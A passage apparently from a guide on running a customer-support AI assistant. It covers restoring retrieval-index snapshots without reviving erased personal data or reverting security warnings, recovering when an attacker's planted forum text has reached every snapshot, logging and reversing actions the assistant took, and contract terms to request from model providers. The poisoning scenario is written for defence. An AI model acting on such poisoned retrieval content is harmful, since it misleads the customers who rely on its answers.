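An old snapshot may contain personal data that the company has since deleted. Restoring the index of 30 September could make a customer's deleted support ticket searchable again. In the EU, for example, people have a legal right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The company therefore has to apply all later deletion records to the restored copy before the assistant uses it to answer questions. Those records should identify documents by number, because repeating the deleted text would preserve it.

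The unalterable snapshots also conflict with the need to delete data. The company can limit this conflict by keeping snapshots for a short, fixed period. It can also encrypt each customer's documents with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase them. The embeddings need the same treatment, since they can reveal much of the original text. How long deleted data may remain in backups depends on the law that applies, so the company should get legal advice before setting the retention period.

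Restoring an earlier index can also undo a security correction. If the company published a warning on 4 October about an update that erases records, the index of 30 September doesn't contain it, and the assistant might recommend the update again. Staff should reapply such corrections along with the deletions. They should also avoid restoring old parsers, connectors or tools that have known security flaws. If only the data is faulty, they can use the old text with the current, repaired software.

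Sometimes nobody knows which state was the last good one. A snapshot that correctly answers the questions that exposed the fault is free of that fault, but it may contain other false posts. An attacker can also plant text so long before anyone notices it that every remaining snapshot contains it. If so, the company can check that nobody has altered its manual and release notes, rebuild the index from only those, and add forum posts back as staff review them. The assistant won't be able to answer some questions in the meantime, but that does less harm than telling customers to skip the backup.

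Restoring an index also doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. If the assistant can deactivate licences, change account details or issue refunds, staff have to find and deal with each action individually. Each action therefore needs its own log entry with the manifest's number, the previous value and the steps for undoing it. The assistant can't recall an email, and a deleted file may exist only in a backup. It is safer to have a person confirm such actions first, or to delay them for an hour so that staff can cancel them.

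### Notice and logging by contract

Staff can get some of the information they need only from the provider. The table lists terms that an operator could request. The periods are suggestions for the accounting company, not industry standards.

| What to ask for | Suggested term | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to weights, defaults, safety filters and serving software | 30 days; within 24 hours after an urgent fix | Staff can compare complaints with the dates of changes |
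| An overlap between old and new models | 60 days | Staff can run the full crossed test |
| Notice before retiring an embedding model | Six months | The company has time to rebuild and test its index |
| Version labels in every response | Model and serving configuration | The manifest can cover the serving software |
| Request records | Kept for 90 days, searchable by request number | The provider can say which requests reached a faulty server |
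| Incident reports | Start, end and list of affected requests | The company knows which answers to correct |

The list of affected requests would be particularly useful for a fault like Anthropic's misrouting in 2025. With it, the accounting company would have needed to check only about 160 answers a day instead of all 20,000.

A small company can rarely negotiate such terms with a large provider, but it can compare the standard terms of different providers and cloud hosts, and ask the makers of its parser and tools for the same commitments. It may also have to choose between privacy and tracing faults, because a provider that deletes requests immediately can't look them up later. In that case the company's own logs are the only record of what the model received and answered.
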